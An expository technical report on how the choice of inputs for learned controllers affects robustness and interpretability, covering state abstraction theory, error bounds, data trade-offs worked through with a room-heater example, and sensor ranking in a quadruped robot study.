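# Simple versus rich inputs for learned controllers: effects on robustness and interpretability

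## What a controller observes and what counts as simpler

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that turns measurements into actions. A computer works out the function from data, instead of an engineer writing it by hand. Learned controllers run heating systems, drive cars and move robot arms. Before the learning starts, someone has to decide which measurements the controller will receive. A common view is that a small set is best, because a controller with few inputs should cope better with unfamiliar conditions and be easier to understand. But a small set may leave out something the task requires.

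A room heater illustrates most of the problem. Suppose its controller decides every five minutes whether to heat, and the designer can give it up to four inputs: the air temperature, whether the window is open, the time of day, and the colour of the interior walls. The temperature is clearly relevant. An open window lets heat escape, and the time of day matters if the occupants want the room warm at breakfast and cooler at night. The wall colour is a distractor, meaning an input that is irrelevant to both the right action and the true reward.

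### The control loop

Every five minutes the controller receives its inputs and picks an action. The next temperature reading partly reflects what the heater just did. Engineers call this closed-loop operation, meaning that the controller's actions affect what it observes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook on learning from reward, reduces every problem of this kind to three signals: the actions, the states on which the controller bases them, and the rewards that define its goal.

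The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next and what reward follows. The observation is what the controller receives at one moment, and it is often less than the state. For example, a thermometer may read 18 degrees both in a room whose walls are still warm from a sunny afternoon and in a room whose walls are cold, but the two rooms will behave differently over the next hour. Ruelens, Iacovella and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy*, designed a thermostat to handle this problem. They assumed that it could not measure the temperature of the building's outer shell, which matters a great deal.

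Under partial observability, a single observation may not be enough to tell two or more states apart, so the controller has to rely on the history of its observations (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022, *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of the loop. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the controller takes action a in state s. Earlier states do not appear in the rule. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future.

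Past values can be part of the present state. In *State variables*, Warren Powell, a specialist in sequential decision problems, gives the example of a price that depends on the prices of the
previous three days. The state is then all three prices, but a common mistake is to call only the latest price the state and the other two history. The preference for a small state dates back at least to 1963, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, whom Powell quotes, described the state as "the minimal amount of information about the past history". When some of the information is unavailable, Powell's remedy is to replace the missing quantity in the state with a probability distribution over it.

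Real controllers have many more candidate inputs than the heater. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) lists 20 observed and controlled variables for one simulated building and 29 for another. For robots, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists camera images, force and touch, language instructions, and proprioception, which is a robot's measurements of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper position. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), a study of GPT-6 moving a robot arm, defines every observation as colour images and proprioception plus a possibly empty set M of optional extras, such as depth maps or touch.

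The state representation is the form in which this information reaches the controller's decision stage. A designer can choose it by hand or have a program learn it. Sutton and Barto call such choices "more art than science".

### How the controller learns

The reward is a single number that scores each step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for an occupied house in Madrid using a reward made of two penalties. One grows with the heat pump's power consumption, and the other with the average number of degrees by which the rooms are outside the occupants' comfort range. The power penalty shrinks as discomfort rises, so saving energy counts for less while the rooms are too cold.

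Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error to maximise the total reward over time. This total is usually discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer chooses the reward's inputs separately from the controller's, and can score the heater on its electricity use without giving the controller the meter reading.

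Behaviour cloning trains the controller to predict an expert's recorded actions, without using a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats it as an ordinary regression problem. For the heater, the data would be a log of when a careful occupant turned the radiator on and off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that in a closed loop, small errors can carry the controller into situations the expert never encountered, so a controller can predict the recorded actions very well and still fail when it has to act. It can also rely on an input that was merely correlated with the expert's choices, which is called causal confusion.

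### Five meanings of "simpler"

People who recommend simple inputs do not always mean the same thing. They may mean fewer measured variables, so that the heater has fewer sensors, or a shorter list of numbers passed to the decision stage. They may also mean fewer bits of information, a shorter history, or a different encoding of the same quantity that makes the right rule easier to state.

An input that takes each value x with probability p(x) carries −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) bits on average, which measures how unpredictable it is. An input that never changes, such as the color of the paint, carries zero bits. A window that is open for one hour in 24 carries about a quarter of a bit per reading if the controller has no other information about it. A thermometer that reads from 10 to 30 degrees carries at most 4.4 bits per reading if it reads in whole degrees, and at most 7.7 if it reads in tenths.

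The full heater has four measured variables and six numbers, because a colour takes three (red, green and blue). Changes that sound like simplifications, or like the opposite, move the counts in different directions:

| Change to the heater | Measured variables | Numbers | Bits | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the wall colour | 4 to 3 | 6 to 3 | same | same |
| Round the temperature to whole degrees | same | same | fewer | same |
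| Give the time as a position on a clock face | same | 6 to 7 | same | same |
| Drop the window sensor, add the last 12 temperatures | 4 to 3 | 6 to 17 | more | none to one hour |

The clock-face row shows re-encoding alone. If the time of day is given as a number from 0 to 24, five to midnight and midnight are at opposite ends of the scale, although they are only five minutes apart. Using the sine and cosine of a 24-hour hand's angle instead puts them close together. This adds an input but makes the rule easier to learn. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats state transformations as a way to improve interpretability in their own right, including changes to the state's structure or meaning as well as reductions in its size.

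Designers do make the trade in the last row. Without a window sensor, the heater can still detect an open window from a sudden fall in temperature, but only if it keeps earlier readings. Ruelens and colleagues did much the same for walls they did not measure. Their thermostat observes the day of the week, the quarter-hour, the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the sunshine. They added the last n indoor temperatures and the last n heating actions, so with n at ten, the five inputs become 25. They then used a neural network to compress the history into a shorter list. Whether the result is simpler than a sensor in the wall depends on what one counts.

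Designers also tend to change several of these at once. *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) defines three input sets for an office building. The smallest holds the electricity price and the current values of the variables that affect the reward. The middle one adds the charge of the heat-storage tanks, a detailed occupancy schedule and past values, and the largest adds price and weather forecasts. This progression is sensible engineering, but the larger sets add sensors, input values and history together, so comparing the three is not enough to determine which kind of simplicity made the difference.

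A controller's input can be simpler because it comes from fewer sensors, carries fewer bits, or is better encoded, and the difference probably matters. Fewer sensors means fewer parts that can break. Fewer bits means fewer false cues for the controller to pick up in training. A good encoding mostly helps people understand the result. The number of bits also depends on the conditions under which it is measured. Suppose the walls of a room stay the same colour throughout training, so that the colour carries no information, and the room is then repainted. A controller that still has the colour as an input now receives values that never occurred in training, and nothing in its training determined how it should respond to them.

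### Measuring robustness and interpretability

Robustness is how well a controller performs under noise, sensor faults and out-of-distribution conditions, meaning conditions its training data did not cover. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for comparing training methods, measures robustness by training a controller, freezing it, and scoring it under a grid of disturbances. These include noisy, biased or missing readings, delays, altered physics such as different friction, and altered scenes.

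A simple summary is the percentage loss, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) compute in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* as the drop from the reference score divided by the reference score. If a heater keeps the room comfortable for 90% of the day normally and 72% with a noisy thermometer, it has lost 20%. They also report the raw scores, which are needed because a heater that manages 50% in both conditions has lost nothing but still performs worse. The raw scores matter when comparing input sets, because a controller without a window sensor has zero percentage loss under window-sensor faults, however badly it heats the room. Wibowo and colleagues also ask that any claim of robustness name the change that was tested, since a controller that holds up under one kind of change may not hold up under another.

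In this report, a controller is interpretable if a person can predict or explain its action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for controllers whose workings are readable in themselves, and reserves "explainability" for analysis applied to a finished controller from outside. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the field has no agreed metric for interpretability, but finds agreement on the notion of simulatability, which concerns how people work out the action from the state. Simulatability includes both how hard it is to reproduce one decision and how hard it is to read the whole policy, and the two can differ. For example, a large decision tree takes a long time to read, but any single decision is quick to follow because it uses only one branch.

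The direct way to measure this is to ask people. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a test in which 30 participants inferred the action a decision tree would choose in the game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded their answers, response times and trust in the controller. Such studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues instead propose rewriting each policy as a plain step-by-step program and measuring its running time and size in bytes. These are reasonable proxies for the reader's effort, though a short program would score well on both even if its inputs meant nothing to the reader.

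### The claim and the main objection

The strong form of the claim is that the smaller of two sets of inputs gives the more robust and more understandable controller. The weak form is that only what the task does not need should be removed. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything needed to act optimally on the task, and minimal if nothing more can be removed without making it insufficient. The weak form recommends the minimal representation, while the strong form gives no reason to stop removing information at that point.

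The reviews that argue for compact inputs defend something close to the weak form. Botteghi and colleagues argue that a few underlying variables can describe many physical systems, and that learning from those variables improves robustness, generalisation and data efficiency. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where the positions and speeds of other vehicles are essential to navigation but the colour of the buildings is irrelevant. They add that too much information can slow learning and make the best policy harder to find, while too little makes the best policy impossible to learn.

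The main objection to simple inputs is that they can omit something the controller needs, which is harder to correct through training than including something irrelevant. If the heater has the wall colour as an input, it can in principle learn to ignore it, though this takes more data. If it has neither the window sensor nor any history, it cannot learn to detect an open window however long it trains, and it will keep heating while the warm air escapes. Some researchers favour richer inputs for this sort of reason. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a model acts better the better it understands the world, which favours representations that capture more of the state.

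Under the weak form, removing what the task does not need cannot, by definition, lower the best achievable score. It is still unclear whether the removal brings any real gain, and whether anyone can tell beforehand what the task does not need. The heater shows why the second question is hard. If it is trained in a winter when nobody opens a window, the window sensor will seem useless until people open windows in spring. If it has two thermometers, the second adds almost no information while both work, so a strict minimiser would remove it. But if the first fails, the second is the only input that still measures the room's temperature.

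## Working out which information the task requires

A designer can work out what a controller must observe by identifying which situations it can safely treat as the same. For example, a heater controller that does not receive the wall colour treats a white room and a blue room at the same temperature as one situation. Removing a sensor, rounding a reading and replacing a camera image with a list of objects all merge situations in this way, and the theory of state abstraction covers all three. Most of the theory assumes that the full state is available and that the designer decides how much of it to pass to the controller.

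### Merging as a function

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each state s to a merged state φ(s). The controller receives φ(s) instead of s, so any two states with the same φ(s) get the same action. In one of Abel's examples, an agent has to reach the far end of a hallway, a grid N squares wide and M squares long. The best move is always forward, regardless of the agent's sideways position. Dropping that position from the state reduces the problem from N × M states to M.

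The value loss of an abstraction φ is the gap in expected total reward between the best controller that receives s and the best controller that receives only φ(s). An abstraction with no value loss is a sufficient representation in the sense of the previous section, but a learning method may still fail to find the best controller that uses it.

### Three criteria

Researchers had proposed many rules for when to merge states by the time Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted them into five criteria. Three of these matter most here. Each is a condition on any two states s₁ and s₂ that φ merges:

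- Model irrelevance: for every action a, the rewards R(s₁, a) and R(s₂, a) are equal, and both states have the same probability of leading to each merged state.
- Q\*-irrelevance: Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.
- Policy irrelevance: π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂), where π\* is an optimal controller. The best action is the same in both states, but what it earns may differ.

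*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes that model irrelevance is also called stochastic bisimulation. It is an exact equivalence, so someone who could only take actions and record the rewards could never tell two equivalent states apart.

The criteria run from strict to loose, so states that satisfy model irrelevance also satisfy Q\*-irrelevance, and states that satisfy Q\*-irrelevance also satisfy policy irrelevance. Li and colleagues define two other criteria. One falls between model irrelevance and Q\*-irrelevance, and requires equal values under every possible controller. The other falls between Q\*-irrelevance and policy irrelevance, and requires the same best action with the same value, whatever the values of the other actions.

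Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a set of input variables policy irrelevant if some optimal controller ignores them. They point out that two variables can each be policy irrelevant even when the pair is not. For example, if a heater has two thermometers that always agree, its controller can do without either one as long as it has the other. A designer who tests the inputs one at a time, and then removes every input found to be irrelevant, would leave the controller with no temperature reading.

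### A heater with eight states

Suppose a heater makes two decisions a day, one in the afternoon and one at bedtime, in a room whose walls are either white or blue. Each afternoon is either empty or occupied. On an empty afternoon, nobody is home and the window is shut, so heating costs 1 in electricity and the room stays warm until bedtime. On an occupied afternoon, someone is home with the window open, so heating also costs 1 and gives 2 in comfort, but the warmth escapes before bedtime. At bedtime, a warm room is worth 3 and a cold room 1, and heating costs 1 with no benefit. There is no discounting.

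| Situation | Heat: reward, then | Off: reward, then | Q\* for heat | Q\* for off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty afternoon | −1, warm evening | 0, cold evening | 2 | 1 |
| Occupied afternoon | +1, cold evening | 0, cold evening | 2 | 1 |
| Warm evening | 2, end | 3, end | 2 | 3 |
| Cold evening | 0, end | 1, end | 0 | 1 |

Each row stands for two states, one per wall colour. Model irrelevance merges the colours and leaves four states. It keeps the two afternoons separate because heating gives a reward of −1 in one and +1 in the other. Q\*-irrelevance also merges the afternoons, since the total rewards for the two actions are 2 and 1 in both, and leaves three states. Policy irrelevance also merges the two evenings, because off is the best action in both. That leaves two states, so the controller needs only a clock to heat in the afternoon and stay off in the evening.

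This rule is optimal, but a controller that has only the clock may fail to learn it. Suppose that three afternoons in four are empty and that the controller uses Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of Q\* after every step. The estimate for an action is its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. With only a clock, every afternoon leads to the same "evening" state, whose value adds equally to heating and to staying off, so the choice depends only on the immediate rewards. Heating averages ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = −0.5 and staying off gives 0, so the controller learns to stay off and earns 1 a day instead of 2.

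Jong and Stone give a four-state example of the same failure, and credit Andrew McCallum with the underlying observation that the distinctions needed to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it. The failure comes from learning step by step. A learner that compared whole days would find that days with afternoon heating total 2 and the others total 1. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, similarly note that policy search, which adjusts the controller directly instead of estimating values for each state, may still work under policy irrelevance.

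The three-state version does not have this problem. The merged afternoon has an average heating reward of −0.5, but a warm evening follows heating three times in four, so the total is −0.5 + ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2. The errors cancel for any mix of afternoons. More generally, Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning converges to an optimal controller under model irrelevance and under Q\*-irrelevance. If the merged states share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the controller explores in a fixed way, though acting on them is still optimal. Under policy irrelevance, both planning and Q-learning can produce a suboptimal controller.

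Under Q\*-irrelevance, a controller loses the ability to cope with a new goal. Suppose the occupants decide that afternoon comfort no longer counts. On an occupied afternoon, heating now incurs a penalty of 1 and leads to a cold evening, for a total of 0, while staying off gives 1. On an empty afternoon, heating is still better, with a total of 2 against 1. A controller that cannot tell the afternoons apart will therefore lose 1 on one kind or the other, however long it retrains. The four-state version still distinguishes them.

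Even model irrelevance depends on the reward. The white and blue rooms are equivalent only because the reward doesn't depend on colour. If the blue paint is fresh and the owner wants it to dry quickly, the rooms are no longer equivalent.

Walsh and colleagues apply the criteria to a grid problem with four input variables, which are the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Q\*-irrelevance keeps X, Y and the colour. A criterion that preserves only the best action and its value keeps X and Y. Policy irrelevance keeps only X, but planning with X alone produces a suboptimal controller. The colour affects only the cost of changing the colour, an action that an optimal controller never needs. A designer therefore has to keep the colour to get accurate values for every action, but not to get good behaviour.

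### Finding out before the problem is solved

Two of the three criteria refer to Q\* or π\*, which we know only after solving the problem. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, say that this often defeats the purpose of exact abstraction. Model irrelevance depends only on the rewards and transitions, but these must also be known, and a stricter criterion usually merges fewer states. Even then, Abel cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the smallest abstraction is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

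One way around this is to solve one problem thoroughly and apply what we learn about its inputs to similar problems. Jong and Stone did this with a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi observes its two coordinates, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination, which makes 500 states. They ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and used a statistical test to check whether a variable was irrelevant, meaning that a single action could be best for all its values. When the passenger was waiting in the upper left corner, they found the destination irrelevant everywhere on the grid. When the passenger was in the taxi, the destination was relevant in all but four squares, where driving north was best for any destination.

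The same input can be useless in one phase of a task and essential in the next, which a single list of required sensors does not show. Jong and Stone therefore drop the destination only inside a temporary sub-controller. The main controller learns when to use the sub-controller and learns to avoid it where the missing input matters. For groups of related tasks, Walsh and colleagues more cautiously keep a variable for a new task if any of the solved tasks needed it. They add that this may fail if there were few solved tasks or if the new one is unusual. In those cases, the solved tasks may not have included a situation where the dropped variable matters.

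### Merging states that are only similar

Exact equality is rare in practice. A room at 18.0 degrees and a room at 18.1 degrees will hardly ever have identical Q-values. When Abel and colleagues generated a random problem with 100 states, exact Q\*-irrelevance merged none of them. They therefore allowed two states to merge if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action, and proved a limit on what this can cost:

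V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V\*(s) is the best possible expected total from state s, V(s) is the total for a controller that is optimal in the merged problem, and γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the designer knows the merged problem exactly, so the bound does not cover errors from learning on limited data. Each merged state's rewards and transitions are a weighted average of those of the states merged into it, and the bound holds for any choice of weights.

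Averaging over merged states introduces an error of at most ε at each future step, and with discounting these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in any Q-value. The controller may overrate a bad action and underrate the best one, each by up to that amount, so a single decision loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. It may make such a mistake at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

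With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the merged states' Q-values are within 0.01 of each other, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2, or a fifth of the maximum. At ε = 0.05 the bound is 10, which is no guarantee because the loss can't exceed the largest possible total. If the controller looks further ahead, the merged states' Q-values must be closer for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99, the largest total is 100, and the bound reaches it at ε = 0.005.

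These are worst cases. Abel and colleagues tested five small problems with γ = 0.95, and the losses were much smaller in most of their experiments. In a ten-state chain, they reduced the number of states without any loss. In the random problem, performance fell gradually as ε rose, because many controllers were nearly optimal. In the taxi problem, the controller kept its full score up to an ε of about 0.025, and then its performance fell sharply. They explain that the taxi has only one goal, so it earns no reward once merging states removes a distinction it needs to reach that goal. In tasks of this kind, a designer who removes information gradually may see no warning before the controller fails.

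A bound based on Q-values still requires knowing Q\*, at least roughly. Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε, which a designer can estimate without solving the problem. But this bound is very loose. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, it limits the loss to about 180, although the loss can never exceed 10. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that depends on the number of states after merging instead of the original number. If the 100 states merge into ten, this version limits the loss to about 1.8 for the same γ and ε.

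### Why the merged process may depend on its past

Merging states can remove a problem's Markov property, because the merged states may leave out something from the past that helps predict the future, even if the original states do not. Starre and colleagues show this with four states and one action. States 1 and 2 merge into A, state 3 becomes B, and state 4 becomes C. After a visit to B, the process always returns to state 1, from which it moves to B with probability 0.6. After a visit to C, the next move out of A leads to B with probability only 0.4.

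An observer who receives only the letters cannot tell which state an A represents, but the letter before it helps. If that letter was B, the probability that the next move leads to B is 0.6, and if it was C, the probability is 0.4. Starting from state 1, the first two moves out of A both lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the moves were independent, this probability would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, where 0.52 is the overall probability that the second move leads to B.

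The same thing happens when a thermometer reads 18 degrees both in a room with warm walls and in a room with cold walls. By merging these states, the designer has made a fully observable problem partially observable. The clock-only heater fails for the same reason, because its reward at bedtime depends on whether it heated the room in the afternoon, and the input "evening" does not include that.

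*Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov state abstraction as one where earlier merged states and actions do not improve predictions of the next reward or the next merged state. This suggests a practical check. If a predictor forecasts the next inputs better when it is also given earlier ones, the current inputs are missing information that the earlier ones contain.

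Merging states under exact model irrelevance always leaves a Markov process, because all the members of a merged state behave alike. Looser merging may not leave a Markov process. Starre and colleagues note that a controller that relies only on its latest observation can then be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, though keeping some memory of earlier observations can help. Losing the Markov property may also do no harm. If a designer merges a single row of Abel's hallway, the square that the agent enters next depends on where it came into the row, so the merged process is not Markov, but walking forward is still the best action.

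Losing this property also affects the theory of learning. Many proofs about how much data is enough assume that the recorded transitions are independent samples, but Starre and colleagues' example shows that they may not be. They prove that a controller can still learn an accurate model of the merged process from dependent samples. Judging by the exponents in their two bounds, the guarantee requires about four times as many samples as it would with independent ones.

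### How much data there is

Merging states has drawbacks, but it makes the problem smaller, and a smaller problem takes less data to learn. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that learning a controller within ε of optimal takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. This rate is for learners that treat every state separately. For them, dropping a yes-or-no input halves the number of states and therefore the data needed. The rate does not apply directly to neural networks, which generalise between similar states. If the learner instead uses d numerical features, and the rewards and transitions are linear in them, the rate Steier gives is d³H⁴/ε², which does not depend on the number of states.

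Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose an abstraction when the data are limited. Their learner estimates a model of the merged problem from a fixed set of recorded transitions, then plans as if the model were correct. With high probability, its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error measures how much the original states in each merged state differ from their average, in rewards and in transitions. More data does not reduce it. The estimation error comes from having few samples, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of samples for the least-sampled pair of merged state and action. Merging more states lowers the estimation error by giving each merged state more samples, but raises the approximation error when those states differ.

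A simpler problem shows the same trade-off in exact numbers. Suppose the designer wants to know how much electricity the heater needs at different outdoor temperatures, and can divide the temperature range into 20 narrow cells or 2 wide ones. The designer has n measurements, spread evenly over the range, each with a noise variance of 1. Each narrow cell gets n/20 measurements, so the mean squared error of its average is 20/n. Each wide cell gets n/2 measurements, which reduces the error from noise to 2/n, but its average differs by 0.3 from the true value for the typical narrow cell inside it, which adds a squared bias of 0.09.

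| Measurements | 20 cells: 20/n | 2 cells: 2/n + 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.092 |

The coarse version, with two wide cells, has a lower error than the fine one below 200 measurements and a higher error above. With 50 measurements, its error is about a third of the fine version's, even though the coarse version is known to be wrong. With 1,000, its error is more than four times the fine version's, and more data will never bring it below 0.09.

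Wide cells have the lower error up to the break-even point, which is the difference in the number of cells times the noise variance, divided by the squared bias, or 18 × 1/0.09 = 200 measurements. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 would move that point to 800, and reducing the bias from 0.3 to 0.1 instead would move it to 1,800. A heater that takes a reading every five minutes collects 200 in less than 17 hours, but consecutive readings are so alike that they carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones. They would also miss most of the range of outdoor temperatures, since one day covers only a few.

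In practice, the designer does not know the bias. Jiang and colleagues propose a test for choosing between two abstractions when the finer one splits the states of the coarser one, for example by adding an input. The learner first computes Q-values with the coarse abstraction. Then, for each fine state and action, it averages the recorded reward plus the discounted coarse value of the next state, and compares this average with the coarse Q-value. If the largest gap is at least twice the fine abstraction's estimation error, noise is unlikely to explain it, and the learner selects the fine abstraction. Otherwise it selects the coarse one. Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss bound is as good as that of the better abstraction, up to a factor that grows with the planning horizon.

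The test has two weaknesses. First, it assumes independent samples, but Starre and colleagues showed that samples may not be independent when a controller collects data as it acts. Second, the bounds behind it are too loose to determine how much data a particular project needs. With γ = 0.9, 20 merged states, two actions and 95% confidence, the estimation part alone stays above the largest possible loss until there are nearly 150,000 samples of every state-action pair. It is probably best to use this theory to predict the direction of the effect, and to find the break-even point by comparing controllers on data held back from training.

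Merging states sometimes involves no trade-off. Hao and colleagues study off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new controller would do from data that another controller recorded. They merge states only if the new controller acts the same way in them and the merged process stays Markov. Under these conditions, merging generally reduces the mean squared error of the estimate, and repeating it reduces the error further. This is the strongest case for using fewer inputs, but it requires knowing that the removed distinctions are irrelevant.

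Steier reports that gathering enough data to plan well for any reward that someone might specify later takes S times as many episodes as learning for one known reward, where S is the number of states. In the four-state heater, that is four times as many episodes. Whether the extra data is worth collecting depends on how likely the occupants are to change their minds.

Which representation is minimal therefore depends on the task, the reward and the amount of data. For the eight-state heater, the minimal representation has two states if a person writes the rule by hand, three if the controller has to learn by Q-learning, and four if the occupants may stop counting afternoon comfort. The definition in the previous section fixes the task and the reward but does not account for the amount of data. With little data, an insufficient representation can give the better controller, as the two wide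 cells did below 200 measurements. An input that was rightly left out of a prototype may therefore be worth adding after a year of operation, when more data is available.

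## Ranking sensors and removing the least useful

Designers of walking robots rarely know the exact transition probabilities or optimal values that the criteria for merging states require. They can instead train a controller with every plausible sensor, score how much each sensor influences the controller's actions, and train a new controller with only the top-scoring sensors. They then compare the two controllers under disturbances to find out whether the removed sensors mattered.

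### Scoring a sensor's influence

One widely used score is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It divides a network's output among its inputs by comparing the actual inputs x with a baseline x′, which represents the absence of information. The credit for input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is its slope with respect to input i. As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. The integral averages the slope along that line, and multiplying this average by the change in input i gives the amount of output credited to that input. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

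Suppose a heater sets its power, in hundreds of watts, by multiplying the temperature gap (how many degrees too cold the room is) by the number of people at home. The room is 3 degrees too cold and two people are home, so the power is 6. The baseline is zero for both inputs. The steepness with respect to the gap equals the number of people, which averages 1 along the line from the baseline to the current inputs, so the gap gets a credit of 3 × 1 = 3. The steepness with respect to the number of people equals the gap, which averages 1.5, so the number of people gets a credit of 2 × 1.5 = 3.

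The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is one person at home instead of none, the number of people averages 1.5 along the line, so the temperature gap gets a credit of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and occupancy gets 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The gap now has three times as much credit as occupancy, even though the controller and its decision are the same.

The main alternative is to retrain the controller without one sensor at a time and measure how much worse it performs. This takes at least one training run per sensor, while integrated gradients needs only one trained controller. Retraining shows how well a new controller can make up for the missing sensor, rather than how much an existing controller uses it, which is what integrated gradients measures.

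The measures differ most when sensors are redundant, like the heater's two thermometers that always agree. Suppose both show the room is 4 degrees too cold. One controller sets its power to 0.7 times the first reading plus 0.3 times the second, which gives credits of 2.8 and 1.2. Another uses weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and behaves identically, but its credits are 0.8 and 3.2. By the retraining measure, neither thermometer matters. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) likewise found in simulations that methods based on retraining gave two inputs less importance as the inputs became more correlated.

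*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) analyses robot controllers by measuring the effects of inputs in combination, because individual gradients or removals do not show which inputs are redundant or complementary. It reruns the robot's task for each measurement, so the scores include the effects of the robot's actions on later observations. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sensors, which limits how finely a designer can divide the sensors.

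Blanking an input in a finished controller takes less computation than retraining, but the resulting drop in performance can reflect both the lost information and the controller's unfamiliarity with blanked inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a set of photographs with a constant value. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the images looking unfamiliar.

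They also found that integrated gradients identified important pixels no better than random choice. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking scoring methods by this kind of test alone, because the structure of the data also affects the results. The finding may not carry over to robots, because a photograph contains thousands of nearly redundant pixels and a robot has only a few dozen readings. It is still a good reason to retrain before trusting a ranking.

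### The quadruped study

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, carried out the whole procedure on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. They trained it to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. The full controller received nine types of reading, totalling 64 numbers: 12 each for joint positions, joint velocities, joint torques and foot positions; three each for the body's position, its linear velocity, its angular velocity and the direction of gravity; and four for foot contact.

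They computed integrated gradients at every time step, with a baseline of zero, and expressed each input type's total over a whole movement as a share of the sum for all types. Joint positions, gravity, linear velocity and angular velocity, which make up 21 of the 64 input numbers, together accounted for about 80%. For trotting and bounding, the same types ranked highest on rough ground with bumps of up to 3 cm, and at gait frequencies of one, two and five cycles a second.

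Zero is an odd baseline for the gravity reading because the robot never receives three zeros. The reading is a direction, so its three numbers always form a vector of length one. The heater example suggests that another baseline could change the percentages, though not necessarily the order.

Yu and colleagues then trained controllers on only the key input types for each skill. Getting up used joint positions and gravity, trotting added linear velocity, and bounding used all four types. They compared these controllers with the full-input ones across ten scenarios, on five measures per skill. For trotting and bounding, these were torque, forward speed, heading, body height and body orientation. The robustness tests in their supplement include a thrown box, rubble underfoot, sensor noise, and changes to the robot's mass and control gains.

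| Skill | Sensor inputs kept, of 64 | Key sensors: average over five measures | Low-ranked sensors: forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | 15 | 94.7% | not applicable |
| Trotting | 18 | 99.1% | 11.7% |
| Bounding | 21 | 93.7% | 5.9% |

Controllers that received only the five low-ranked sensor types kept just 57.3% of the full controller's heading accuracy in both gaits. For getting up, the low-ranked types could produce a controller about as good as the others, but training succeeded much less often.

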